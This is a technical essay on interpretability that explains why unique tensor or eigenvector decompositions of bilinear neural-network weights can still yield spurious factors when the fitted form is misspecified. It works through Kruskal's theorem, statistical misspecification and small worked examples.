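# Unique but misspecified decompositions of neural network weights

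## What a unique decomposition of weights does and does not promise

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by arrays of learned numbers, called weights, and most layers also apply a nonlinear step. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody can look up what a given weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by taking a trained network apart and looking for the separate steps it carries out.

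One method looks for the steps of a network's computation using only its weights. An analyst writes an array of weights as a sum of simple pieces and treats each piece as a candidate for a step. Infinitely many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, but under fairly mild conditions only one set adds up to a given tensor, which here means an array with three or more indices. To infer from this uniqueness that the pieces are the network's own, the analyst must also assume that the computation really has the form of such a sum, with that number of terms. Fitting procedures usually return one definite answer even when this assumption is false, and it is not obvious what the answer means in that case.

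### A layer written as a tensor

The cleanest setting is the bilinear layer. It takes an input vector x, forms two linear readings of it, Lx and Rx, multiplies them entry by entry (the operation ⊙), and mixes the products with a third matrix:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Each entry of Lx ⊙ Rx is one hidden unit, or neuron. Expanding the products gives the k-th output as a sum over pairs of inputs,

y_k = Σ_ij A_kij x_i x_j, with A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj,

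where h runs over the hidden units. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define the layer in both ways, and append a constant 1 to x so that the same formula also covers bias terms. The three-index array A fixes everything the layer does, although only the part of it that is symmetric in i and j affects the output. For a single output k, the slice of A is a matrix of weights on pairs of inputs, which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an interaction matrix. Bilinear layers are not what most large models use. By the account of Pearce and colleagues, they beat layers with the older ReLU activation at language modelling but fall slightly short of SwiGLU, a gated variant that prevails in competitive models. Their attraction is that no activation function stands between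 the weights and the algebra.

A rank-one term is the outer product of three vectors, d ⊗ u ⊗ v, with entries d_k u_i v_j. It is the simplest kind of three-index tensor. As part of a layer, it takes the dot products of the input with u and with v, multiplies the two numbers, and writes the product to the output along d. A CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, and the tensor's CP rank is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) note in their review, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, that two freedoms always remain. The terms can come in any order, and within a term one can double d and halve u without changing anything. A decomposition that is fixed apart from these two freedoms is called essentially unique.

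### Why a third index fixes the factors

The same matrix can be decomposed into different pieces. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). It also equals uuᵀ + vvᵀ, with u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2, and any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors works too. In general, if X = ABᵀ, then X = (AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ for every invertible matrix M. The singular value decomposition is unique only because it also requires the vectors on each side to be perpendicular, and even then only if the singular values differ. We can't infer from the matrix itself that its "real" pieces are perpendicular.

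With a third index, the corresponding sum is e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂. Replacing e₁ and e₂ by u and v left the identity matrix unchanged, but here it gives a different tensor, and no other pair of rank-one terms sums to the original. The third index acts like a second matrix that the same factors must reproduce, and few sets of factors can reproduce both.

Joseph Kruskal's theorem makes this precise. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that *every* choice of k of its columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank asks only for *some* independent set of that size. A matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) therefore has rank 2 but k-rank 1. Suppose a tensor is a sum of r rank-one terms, and collect the d vectors as the columns of one matrix, the u vectors as the columns of a second and the v vectors as the columns of a third. The decomposition is essentially unique if

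k_D + k_U + k_V ≥ 2r + 2.

In the example above all three k-ranks are 2, and 6 = 2·2 + 2, so the condition just holds. It fails if two terms share a reading direction. Then d₁⊗u⊗v₁ + d₂⊗u⊗v₂ has k_U = 1 and a total of at most 5. The decomposition is not unique in this case, because factoring out the common u leaves the matrix d₁v₁ᵀ + d₂v₂ᵀ, which can be split into two terms in many ways. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so in other cases a decomposition can be unique even though the condition fails.

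For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, no k-rank can exceed 512. The three k-ranks therefore sum to at most 1,536, so 2r + 2 ≤ 1,536 and Kruskal's condition covers at most 767 terms. By comparison, transformers, the architecture behind current language models, commonly have about four hidden units per input dimension, which would mean 2,048 terms here.

Results on generic uniqueness allow many more terms. A property is generic if it holds for all choices of factors except a set of zero volume, so factors drawn at random have it with probability one. For tensors of size I × I × I, Borsoi and colleagues give the bound r < ⌈I³/(3I − 2)⌉ − 1 on the number of terms r. With I = 512, this allows up to 87,494 terms, which is more than a hundred times Kruskal's limit and far more than the number of hidden units in any ordinary layer of that size.

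Kruskal's condition can be checked for a particular set of factors, but a generic result describes typical factors and does not establish whether a given trained layer is typical. A layer designed with L = R, for instance, is in the exceptional set of zero volume and needs a separate theorem. A layer near but outside the exceptional set has a unique decomposition in principle, but its factors may change a lot when the weights change slightly.

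### The hidden units are already an answer

The formula for A poses a difficulty because it is already a CP decomposition. Each hidden unit h contributes one rank-one term, made of its column of D, its row of L and its row of R. Pearce and colleagues use this when they write the interaction matrix for any chosen output direction as a weighted sum of the hidden units' rank-one matrices. Anyone with the weights can therefore read off an exact decomposition of a bilinear layer without searching for one.

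If one of the uniqueness theorems applies to these terms, then no shorter exact decomposition exists, and every exact decomposition with the same number of terms consists of the same hidden units, reordered and rescaled. An algorithm that succeeds perfectly will therefore return the original neurons rather than discover different components.

Getting different factors requires a longer or a shorter sum. A longer sum is not unique, since even one extra term allows infinitely many exact answers, and the analyst must then choose among them by an added criterion such as sparsity. A shorter sum is inexact unless the layer is redundant, for example because two hidden units are proportional, and in that case finding the shorter sum amounts to pruning. Otherwise it leaves a residual, the difference between the tensor and its fit, and its factors are those of the fitted tensor, not of the layer. Shorter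 sums are the usual choice, and for them the meaning of "unique" needs care.

The need to replace a network's hidden units with other units depends on how hard the hidden units are to interpret. For some years most researchers assumed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained separate models, such as sparse autoencoders, to find better units. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units than those researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are so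 far unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would seem to have unrelated functions.

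*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that the field uses several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that the same unit can pass one and fail another. Legible pieces can also be very numerous. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one mixture-of-experts model, and the loss, the measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In all four families of conventional (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per word-piece of text, but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

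Most of this evidence comes from gated layers with an activation function, so it applies to bilinear layers only by analogy. Still, it affects the case for replacing the exact sum with a shorter, approximate one. Almost any readable approximation would be an improvement if the exact pieces were unreadable. But if most of them can be read one at a time, the reason to prefer an approximation is that it has fewer terms, and we need some assurance that those terms describe the network and not only how the approximation was fitted.

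### Identifiable networks

The strongest case for caring about uniqueness comes from work on whole networks. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activation function raises each hidden value to a fixed power. A network is identifiable if its input–output behaviour determines its weights, and with them its hidden representations, up to reordering and rescaling the units. The paper calls identifiability "critical to ensure interpretability in representation learning". Without it, two quite different sets of hidden units could produce exactly the same function. Explaining one set would then not yet explain the function, and the network's behaviour would give no reason to prefer that set over the other.

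With one hidden layer and squares as the activation, such a network is a bilinear layer with L = R. Its weights are a CP decomposition with two equal factors, so Kruskal's condition applies directly. For deeper networks, the main theorem considers each pair of successive layers as a small network, treating its input as no wider than the narrowest layer up to that point. If every such block is finitely identifiable, meaning that for almost all weights only finitely many inequivalent settings give the same function, then so is the deep network. Networks whose layers never widen are therefore finitely identifiable with squares as the activation, provided that they have at least two units per layer and at least two outputs. With one output, the last activation must be a cube or higher power, because a single output made of squares is a quadratic form, which has the same problem as any other matrix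 in that its terms can be mixed freely.

Usevich and colleagues only conjecture that deep networks have a single representation and not just finitely many. They also give an example that shows why "for almost all weights" is needed. Consider the pair of outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, even when each two-layer block in both networks has a unique decomposition. For example, one network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and the difference, and squares again to output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Another starts by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and squares both. This gives the first output directly, and subtracting 4x₁²x₂² from it gives the second. Both networks are exact, but they share no first step. Such coincidences have zero volume among all possible weights.

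The theorems also take the architecture as given. Usevich and colleagues prove that allowing one more unit in any hidden layer of any of these networks gives infinitely many representations of the same function. Someone who knows the function but is wrong about the width by one therefore loses the guarantee. Identifiability in this sense applies only to networks inside the assumed family, not to the family member nearest to a network outside it.

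### Three questions that "unique" runs together

Three questions are largely independent: whether the exact decomposition is unique, whether the best approximation is unique, and whether either one matches the network's computation. People who argue that the factors are meaningful often infer a yes to one question from a yes to the one before it.

Exact decompositions of bilinear layers are probably unique in most cases, for the reasons already given, and the unique part is the set of hidden units.

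Uniqueness is easy to obtain for best approximations. *Complex best r-term approximations almost always exist in finite dimensions* (Qi, Michałek and Lim, 2017) proves a lemma about a very broad class of closed sets, including every closed set that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. The points with more than one nearest member of such a set form a set of lower dimension than the surrounding space, and so have zero volume. For a circle in the plane, for example, only the centre has more than one nearest point on the circle. The lemma makes no assumption about where the target point came from, so it applies equally to a tensor built from r clean terms plus a little noise and to one that has nothing to do with sums of r terms.

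However, when r is 2 or more, the set of real tensors that are sums of at most r terms is not closed in general. The nearest point to a layer may then be only a limit of such sums, so some layers have no best fit. This problem does not arise for r = 1, and by a theorem in *The number of singular vector tuples* (2012), almost every real tensor has a unique best rank-one approximation.

When a best fit with r terms exists, an analyst can apply Kruskal's condition to the fit itself. If the condition holds, the fit's factors are also essentially unique. A best fit can exist and satisfy the condition whether the residual contains 5% or 60% of the tensor's squared norm. Neither the fit's existence nor Kruskal's condition refers to what the network computes.

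The number of terms, r, matters more for tensors than for matrices. The best rank-k approximation of a matrix is the sum of the first k terms of its singular value decomposition, so raising k adds terms without changing the earlier ones. For tensors, as *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) notes, the best rank-one approximation may not be a term of the best rank-two approximation. A factor can therefore be uniquely determined at r = 5 and absent at r = 6. This makes r one of the fit's assumptions, and the analyst usually chooses it.

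A fit is *misspecified* when it assumes a form or number of terms that the network's computation does not have. A factor is *spurious* when the fit determines it but it matches no separate step of that computation. A misspecified fit can still have factors that are not spurious. For example, the tensor 3e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ has two terms, so a fit with one term is misspecified. The best such fit is 3e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁, which is exactly one of the two steps, and it leaves a residual of one tenth of the squared norm. The terms here are perpendicular, and the fit drops the weaker one. Whether a misspecified fit also recovers a true step in layers with a less simple structure has to be checked case by case.

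### Where a wrong model settles

Statisticians have a well-developed account of what an estimate means when the model behind it is false. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which starts from data drawn independently from some distribution g. An analyst fits a family of distributions f(x; θ) by choosing the θ that makes the average of log f over the data as large as possible. As the data accumulate, this average approaches its expected value under g. Making that expectation large is the same as making

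E_g[log g(x) − log f(x; θ)]

small, because the first term does not involve θ. The quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far f is from g. White proved that under regularity conditions, one of which is that a single θ minimises the divergence, the estimate converges to that θ. If g belongs to the family, the limit is the truth. If it does not, the limit is the closest member of the wrong family, where the divergence decides what counts as close. Econometricians call it the pseudo-true value.

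A straight line fitted to a parabola is unique but misspecified. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line is y = x − 1/6. This line is unique, and enough data will determine its slope of 1 to any desired precision. But if x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the least-squares line becomes y = 2x − 2/3, with twice the slope. Each slope is correct for the line closest to the parabola over that range of x, but neither is part of the rule y = x².

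Decomposing weights involves no sampling, because all the weights are available. More optimisation takes the place of more data, with longer runs and more random starting points. If all the runs arrive at the same factors, that is decent evidence that they have found the best fit and that it is unique. It is not evidence that the network works that way, because the runs would also agree if they had found the pseudo-true value of a misspecified model.

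In a weight decomposition, the measure of error that the analyst minimises, here called the metric, plays the role of the divergence. The result depends on the metric, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make explicit in their measure of similarity between networks, where the metric determines which directions in weight space count. A simple metric sums the squared differences between weights. Another, which they derive, makes the inner product of two weight tensors equal to the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs. Averaging over real inputs, which are seldom Gaussian, would give a third.

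If the tensor is exactly a sum of r terms, the choice of metric hardly matters, because the error can reach zero, and zero error under one metric means zero error under every other metric that counts all directions. When some error is unavoidable, different metrics weight the errors differently and can lead to different factors. The best fit of a misspecified form therefore depends on the metric, just as the line's best slope depended on the range of x.

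### What to compare a factor with

Calling a factor spurious requires some independent knowledge of what the network computes, and the reliability of that knowledge varies a good deal. It is most reliable for a layer built by hand, because whoever chose the weights also chose the steps of the computation, and the fitted factors can be compared with those steps. Comparing them with the function alone is not enough, because the pair of quartic polynomials above can be computed exactly in two different ways.

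A network trained on a task with an explicit rule provides a weaker test of a decomposition. Pearce and colleagues used an image classifier whose training labels depended on how closely an image resembled one particular handwritten "1", or the negative of that image. They checked whether the pieces they extracted from the weights computed this resemblance, and the leading piece did. If the pieces had not matched the rule, the method might have been at fault, or the network might have learned another way to do the task, since training rewards only correct labels.

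A language model trained on ordinary text has no such rule, so researchers have to infer the steps from experiments. Tigges and colleagues switched off activations, traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and then described what the neuron does. They tested each description by replacing the neuron's activity with a simulation based only on that description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. Such experiments show what a unit does when someone intervenes on it, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they do not provide a complete list of steps for judging whether a set of factors is correct.

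Low reconstruction error does not show that a decomposition has found the algorithm the network uses. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a decomposition can reproduce a network's activations almost perfectly while using approximate heuristics instead of the underlying function, in which case it describes a different algorithm rather than an incomplete version of the right one.

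## Two overlapping features fitted with one factor

A decomposition can leave almost no error and still miss every feature, and this can happen in a layer small enough to solve by hand. Take two features with directions a and b, both of length 1. The layer measures how strongly each one is present in the input x, squares the two strengths, and writes each square back along its own direction:

y = (a·x)² a + (b·x)² b

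Its tensor is T = a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b. Unless a and b are parallel, all three k-ranks are 2 and Kruskal's condition holds, so this two-term form is essentially unique. It is also correct, because we built in these two steps. If an analyst who does not know this fits a single term, the result depends on how much the features overlap, measured by their cosine similarity c = a·b.

### The best single factor

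By a theorem of Banach that Friedland and Stawiska (2013) recall in *Best approximation on semi-algebraic sets and k-border rank approximation of symmetric tensors*, every symmetric tensor has a best rank-one fit that is itself symmetric. We can therefore look for a fit of the form λ x⊗x⊗x, where x has length 1. For a given x, the best λ is

g(x) = (a·x)³ + (b·x)³,

and the fit then explains g(x)² of the tensor's squared norm, which is 2 + 2c³. The best x is the one that makes g largest. It lies in the plane of a and b, since any component outside the plane only shrinks both dot products.

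Let θ be half the angle between a and b, and φ the angle between x and their bisector. With s = cos θ and t = cos φ,

g = 2st[s²t² + 3(1 − s²)(1 − t²)], and dg/dt = 6s[(1 − s²) + (4s² − 3)t²].

The square bracket in the derivative is linear in t². It is positive at t = 0 and equals 3s² − 2 at t = 1. If 3s² − 2 is positive, g rises until t = 1, so the best factor is unique and lies on the bisector. Since s² = (1 + c)/2, this happens whenever c is above 1/3. When c is below 1/3, g peaks before t = 1, so there are two equally good factors, one on each side of the bisector, with cos²φ = (1 − c)/(2 − 4c).

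| Cosine of a and b | Best single factor | Angle to the nearest feature | Squared norm explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | two, tied | 0.7° | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | two, tied | 4° | 50.8% |
| 0.3 | two, tied | 16° | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | one, on the bisector | 30° | 75.0% |
| 0.7 | one, on the bisector | 23° | 91.5% |
| 0.9 | one, on the bisector | 13° | 99.2% |

At cosine 0.2, the fit misses about half of the squared norm, but its factor is close to a true feature. At 0.5, the residual is much smaller, but the factor is 30° from both features. At 0.9, the residual is only 0.8%, and the factor still corresponds to neither of the layer's two steps. It is a merged factor that lies between a and b, and it is spurious in the sense defined earlier. The residual is small here because the two features are hard to tell apart, so it is not evidence that the fit has separated them.

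In a casual comparison, the merged factor at cosine 0.9 could also be mistaken for a true feature. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with both a and b, so a researcher looking for either feature could report a match. The fitted term differs clearly from the real layer on inputs that contain one feature without the other. For an input of length 1 in the plane of a and b, perpendicular to b, the real layer's output has length 0.19 and points along a. The fitted term's output has length 0.09, less than half as much, and points along the bisector instead. Such inputs contribute little to the total error because the layer responds weakly to them.

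The ties at low overlap depend on the two features having exactly equal strength. If the term for a is 1% stronger, the factor near a becomes the unique best fit. That fit omits the other feature, which is almost as strong.

### Allowing a second term

If the analyst allows two terms, the best fit is exact and its factors are a and b. The bisector, which was the unique best single factor, is no longer among them. The Eckart–Young theorem rules this out for matrices. Kolda (2003), in *A counterexample to the possibility of an extension*, showed that the theorem does not extend to tensors, even when the terms must be perpendicular to one another. That restriction removes the kind of overlap that causes the problem in T, so overlap can't fully explain why the theorem fails for tensors.

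A common shortcut is to peel off terms one at a time: find the best single term, subtract it, and repeat on what remains. To see what this does to T, let m be the unit vector along the bisector and d the unit vector perpendicular to it, so that a = s m + √(1 − s²) d and b = s m − √(1 − s²) d. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

T = 2s³ m⊗m⊗m + 2s(1 − s²)(m⊗d⊗d + d⊗m⊗d + d⊗d⊗m).

For c above 1/3, the first term is the merged factor and the rest is the residual. The residual has rank 3, so it needs three terms, even though the original sum had only two.

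Stegeman and Comon (2009), in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, proved that this is the normal outcome for real 2×2×2 tensors. Any tensor of that size consists of two 2×2 matrices, X₁ and X₂. When X₁ is invertible, the eigenvalues of X₂X₁⁻¹ reveal the rank. Two different real eigenvalues mean rank 2 and complex eigenvalues mean rank 3. A repeated eigenvalue with only one eigenvector also means rank 3, but on the border between the two regions. For almost every starting tensor, whether symmetric or not, subtracting the best rank-one term lands exactly on this border. Our residual is an example: in the coordinates m and d, with X₁ as the slice for d, the product has zero as its only eigenvalue and a single eigenvector. (Tensors on this border also have no best two-term fit, a problem that a later section takes up.)

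Stegeman and Comon conjecture from numerical experiments that the result extends to p×p×2 tensors. They also note that peeling does work when a rotation of each index makes the tensor diagonal, which for T means that the features are perpendicular.

The second peeled factor is even less informative than the first. It is the unit vector x that maximises 3(m·x)(d·x)². The maximum occurs at m·x = 1/√3, which is 54.7° from the bisector on either side. This angle does not depend on the angle between a and b, so it is the same for every c above 1/3. At cosine 0.9, the second factor is 42° from the nearer feature. Together, the two peeled terms explain 99.5% of the squared norm at cosine 0.9 and 86% at cosine 0.5. An analyst would see a falling residual and two definite directions, but neither direction is a feature. Fitting two terms jointly would have recovered both features exactly.

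Refitting can repair this. *Rank-1 Tensor Approximation Methods* (2015) proves that an iterative version of peeling recovers the exact CP decomposition, provided that the residuals avoid a cone of directions whose volume can be arbitrarily small. So the problem comes from freezing each term before finding the next, not from the rank-one steps themselves. But the guarantee covers only tensors that have an exact decomposition with the assumed number of terms, so it doesn't apply when that number is wrong.

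### Why almost every best fit is unique

Above cosine 1/3, the merged factor is the only best one-term fit. This uniqueness is little evidence in its favour, because almost every tensor that has a best rank-r fit has only one. That follows from the lemma of Qi and colleagues described earlier.

Friedland and Stawiska's proof of a similar theorem explains why. If a point has two nearest neighbours in the set of allowed fits, moving towards either one reduces the distance to the set. The neighbours lie in different directions, so the distance has a kink at that point, like the ridge of a roof. Friedland and Stawiska show that such kinks can occur only on a set of zero volume. The tie at cosine 0.2 belongs to that zero-volume set, so a 1% change in strength was enough to break it.

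Their theorem covers many smooth metrics besides squared error, including the sum of the p-th powers of the errors for any rational p above 1, so each of these metrics generally has its own unique best fit.

The result is stronger over the complex numbers, where Qi and colleagues prove that almost every tensor has a unique best rank-r fit. They extend the theorem to sums of block terms and to tensor networks, both of which later sections apply to weights. But a layer's weights are real, and real tensors have zero volume among complex ones, so the theorem does not by itself guarantee that a particular layer has a unique best fit.

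Uniqueness is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, because a wrong model would almost always give a unique answer too. For a typical layer, the best fits with five, six and seven terms are each unique if they exist, but they cannot all be the list of steps that the layer carries out.

Evidence that the tensor is close to a true sum of r terms would be more useful. In *Guarantees for existence of a best canonical polyadic approximation*, Evert and De Lathauwer (2021) calculate a radius around a suitable tensor of rank r within which every tensor has a best rank-r fit and every such fit has a unique CP decomposition. For T, written in coordinates for the plane of a and b, the radius is (1 − c)√(1 − c²)/4. This is 7% of the tensor's norm at cosine 0.5 and 0.6% at cosine 0.9. The radius is a guaranteed minimum, so larger errors may also be harmless.

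To use this guarantee, the analyst must already have good reason to think that a tensor of rank r lies nearby. Constraining the factors can ensure that a best fit exists, but Evert and De Lathauwer warn that this may hide the real problem, for instance that the CP form is wrong for the data or that r is too small.

### How far the factors move

Factors can be unique and still change a lot when the weights change a little. Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with a condition number. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, study one for a broad family that includes CP and block-term decompositions. Roughly, it is the largest ratio of how far the terms move to how far the tensor moves, for very small changes. With a condition number of 30, an error of 0.001 in the tensor can shift the terms by up to 0.03.

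The condition number of the correct two-term decomposition of T is about 1.3 when the cosine between a and b is 0.2, 2.4 when it is 0.5, and 30 when it is 0.9. When a and b are nearly parallel, moving one can almost compensate for moving the other, so quite different pairs of features produce nearly the same tensor.

We can do the same calculation for the merged factor by treating it as the best one-term fit and computing how far it moves when T changes. For c above 1/3 the ratio is (1 + c)/(3c − 1), which is 3 at c = 0.5 and 1.1 at c = 0.9. So at high overlap the spurious factor is far more stable than the two true ones. Adding a little noise to the weights, refitting, and keeping the factors that barely move can rule out factors that depend on accidents of the fit. Here, though, this test would rank the merged factor above the actual features.

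Condition numbers were not designed to detect this kind of mistake. *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (2016) considers an analyst who has approximate data but wants to interpret the rank-one terms of the true low-rank tensor behind them. The condition number estimates how far the computed terms may be from the true ones. If a tensor has no exact decomposition with r terms, the problem as the paper defines it has no solution, and there are no true terms to measure the distance from.

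A decomposition may be poorly conditioned even when its form is right. *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. Most individual tensors could still be reasonably well conditioned, because a few extremely sensitive ones can make the average infinite. An analyst should therefore compute the condition number for the decomposition at hand instead of relying on an average.

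### Simulations with too few or too many terms

Simulations show similar behaviour in larger tensors, which matters because two features in a plane might be too simple to be representative. Tuller, Ballard and colleagues (2026), in *Newton's Method for CP Decomposition*, mainly compare fitting algorithms, but in one experiment they deliberately use the wrong number of terms. They built noiseless 200×200×200 tensors from 12 rank-one terms of equal strength. The vectors for different terms overlapped heavily, with a cosine of 0.9 on each index. They then fitted 10, 12 and 14 terms, in five trials each with up to 200 iterations. To measure recovery, they matched fitted terms to true ones and computed a score based on cosine similarity, where 1 means exact recovery.

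With 12 terms, the residual was zero at the solution, as expected. The results resembled those of a companion experiment with ten true terms and ten fitted terms, in which the Gauss–Newton method and Newton's method each recovered the factors with a score of 1.

With 10 terms, the relative error, measured as a ratio of norms, was only about 0.02. The fit therefore missed about 0.04% of the squared norm, even though two of the twelve terms had no counterpart in the fit. Newton's method converged in every trial, so the small error was not caused by stopping early.

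That error is too small for the ten fitted terms to be ten of the true ones. Given the overlaps, keeping ten true terms and dropping two would leave a relative error of 0.18. Optimally adjusting the strengths of the ten would reduce this to 0.077, still almost four times the error Tuller and colleagues found. Some of the fitted directions must therefore differ from the true ones to compensate for the missing terms. Merging is a plausible explanation, because if eight true terms stay as they are and the other four merge in pairs, each pair into the bisector solution above, the relative error is 0.023. The optimiser may instead have spread the adjustment over all ten terms.

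Another experiment in the same paper shows that the size of the residual is a poor guide to the quality of the factors. Tuller and colleagues used the correct number of terms, ten, but added so much noise that even the true model had a relative error of about 0.5, or 25% of the squared norm. Newton's method still reached a recovery score of about 0.99 in four of five trials. By contrast, a fit with two terms too few can have wrong factors even when its residual is only 0.04%.

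With 14 terms, the error can again reach zero, but the solution is no longer unique. Gauss–Newton converged in four trials and Newton's method in two. Some runs that converged still scored below 1 because a true term can split between two fitted terms, and the score matches it to only one.

A decomposition with one term too many can do worse than split a feature. For the pair a and b, it can fit the layer exactly and still include any direction x in their plane as a factor, however unrelated x is to either feature. Subtracting a small enough multiple of x⊗x⊗x from T leaves a remainder of rank 2, because every 2×2×2 tensor close enough to T has rank 2. Adding the subtracted term back gives an exact three-term decomposition of the layer that contains x.

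In *Heteroskedastic Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition*, Ritscher and Llosa-Vite (2026) found that underestimating a tensor's rank was generally more harmful than overestimating it, which at first seems to favour using extra terms. They tested ordinary CP and their own method, which also estimates how noisy each entry of the tensor is. They fitted one to five terms to a signal of rank 3, using tensors of four sizes from 15×12×18 to 60×48×72, and ran 50 simulations. Both methods did worst with too few terms.

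However, they measured success by the distance between the whole fitted tensor and the true signal. An extra term does little damage by that measure, because the sum can be nearly right even when the individual terms are not. A few extra terms may therefore be a sensible precaution when removing noise from a tensor. But they also make the decomposition non-unique, and uniqueness is the reason to read each term as a step in a network's computation.

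Ritscher and Llosa-Vite also found that with too few terms, ordinary CP sometimes came closer to the true signal than their more flexible method. They point out that their method maximises a likelihood, and a higher likelihood need not mean a smaller distance to the truth. The method also estimates the noise from the residuals, so missing terms distort that estimate. Similarly, part of a residual that an analyst dismisses as noise may be a feature that the fit had no term for.

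## Eigenvectors of an image classifier's bilinear layer

The fits in the previous section that gave unique but wrong factors always left some error. A decomposition can also be unique and reproduce the weights perfectly, yet return factors that match no step of the computation. This can happen with Pearce and colleagues' method for bilinear layers, which splits one output at a time into eigenvectors. They tested it mainly on small image classifiers, where many eigenvectors look like parts of digits or clothes.

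### From one output to its eigenvectors

The method starts from a direction u in the layer's output space. In a digit classifier, u could hold the weights that the final layer uses to compute the score for the digit 5. Multiplying each slice of the tensor A by the matching entry of u and adding the results gives a single interaction matrix:

Q = Σ_k u_k A_k

For an input x, the number xᵀQx is the layer's contribution to that score. Since only the symmetric part of Q affects the score, we can replace Q by (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and the spectral theorem then guarantees that

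Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ, and therefore xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

The eigenvectors v_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalues λ_i are real numbers. The score is now a weighted sum of squares, with no products between different eigenvectors, so their contributions add up. The k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value give the best rank-k approximation of Q, and all the terms together give Q exactly.

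If the eigenvalues all differ, the decomposition is unique apart from the order and signs of the eigenvectors. As with the singular value decomposition, it is unique because the vectors must be orthogonal. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in Q can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. In one digit classifier, for example, the leading positive eigenvalues for the digit 5 include 0.11 and 0.10. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) studies this problem for principal components, which are the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. With 1,000 samples, its criterion treats two eigenvalues as distinct only if their relative gap is at least about 21%. That threshold does not apply directly to weights, which involve no sampling, but differences between training runs could have an effect similar to sampling noise.

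### Exact, unique and spurious

Take the two features a and b from the previous section, now at 60° to each other, and a layer that adds their squares into one output:

Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ

The eigenvectors are the bisector of the features a and b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and the direction perpendicular to it in their plane, with eigenvalue 0.5. The decomposition is exact because the residual is zero, and unique because the eigenvalues differ. But the bisector is 30° from both features and the other eigenvector is 60° from both, so neither of the layer's two steps appears in the decomposition and both factors are spurious.

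The bisector was also the best single factor for a and b, but that fit had too few terms. Here the bisector appears even though the number of terms is right, because the fitted vectors must be perpendicular. Two features at 60° cannot both be among them.

Making the features almost perpendicular doesn't align the eigenvectors with them. If the features' cosine is c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and the top eigenvector is still the bisector for any positive c. At c = 0.01, it is almost 45° from each feature. A difference in strength helps more. If the angle is again 60° but the term for a is twice as strong as the term for b, the top eigenvector moves to 15° from a, and the other eigenvector is 45° from b.

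Fluid researchers use perpendicular patterns in a similar way, to summarise how temperature varies across a rotating tank. *Benchmarking in a rotating annulus* (2014) cautions that these patterns need not correspond to the system's dynamical modes.

### Adding a second output

With only one output, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two features from the two eigenvectors, because both pairs give exactly the same function. Now suppose that the layer also has a second output:

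Q₂ = aaᵀ − bbᵀ

Decomposing this output separately gives eigenvalues of about 0.87 and −0.87, and each eigenvector is 15° from a feature. The two outputs together now have four eigenvectors, none of which is a or b.

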